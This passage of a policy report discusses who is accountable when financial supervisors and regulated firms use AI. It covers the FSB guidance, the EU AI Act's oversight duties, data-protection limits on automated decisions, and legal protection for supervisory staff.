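Much of the 2026 debate concerned the firms that authorities supervise. Lai (2026), in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, reported the FSB's final guidance in October. Its 12 sound practices are for financial institutions, and the FSB had said in the consultation that it did not intend them to be an international standard. A supervisor can use them for its own tools but is not required to.

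Most participants in the Bank of England's roundtables with regulated firms saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI (Bank of England, 2026). But general rules can leave it unclear what an accountable person must do. Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm. The lawyer David Rundle argues that AI exposes a gap in this accountability, and that the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) recent findings on good practice give little indication of what it expects (Rundle, 2026, in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*).

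Some authorities have set rules for themselves. Benford (2024), in *TRUSTED AI*, presented principles under which the Bank of England's own models should be targeted, reliable, understood, secure, stress-tested, ethical and durable. The Bank and the FCA have also chosen to apply the main ideas of the Senior Managers Regime to their own senior staff. Such commitments make it easier to identify who is responsible, but an authority can change them on its own, and a bank may be unable to enforce them in court.

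The strongest binding rules often predate generative AI. In the euro area, the regulation that gives the ECB its supervisory powers requires it to hear a bank before taking most decisions against it, and to state its reasons. The bank can request an internal review and go to the EU courts. These rules apply whether a person or an LLM wrote the first draft, but they do not require the ECB to measure how often its reviewers miss errors.

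The EU's AI Act covers public authorities as well as companies. For systems on its high-risk list, it requires users to keep logs and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It also requires those people to be aware of automation bias. The list includes uses such as judging a person's creditworthiness, but not checking a bank's recovery plan, so these safeguards may be voluntary for a supervisor that uses AI for that task.

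Data protection law matters when an output concerns a person, such as a candidate for a bank's board. EU law generally restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score could be such a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the restriction might still apply to an authority if an official approved every AI rating of a candidate without examining it.

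The Gujarat tax administration's instructions after the Faiz case are an example of a more specific rule. They are easier to enforce than a general promise of human oversight because a court can ask whether an officer opened the official judgment.

Accountability also has different consequences for firms and supervisors. A regulator can fine a bank's executive, while many countries protect supervisory staff from lawsuits over actions they take in good faith. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommends this protection so that staff can act without fear of being sued. A bank harmed by a supervisor's AI error may therefore get the decision cancelled but receive no compensation. Much of the pressure on the responsible official has to come from inside the authority or from the parliament that oversees it. Both need the incident reports and measured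 miss rates to know what to ask.
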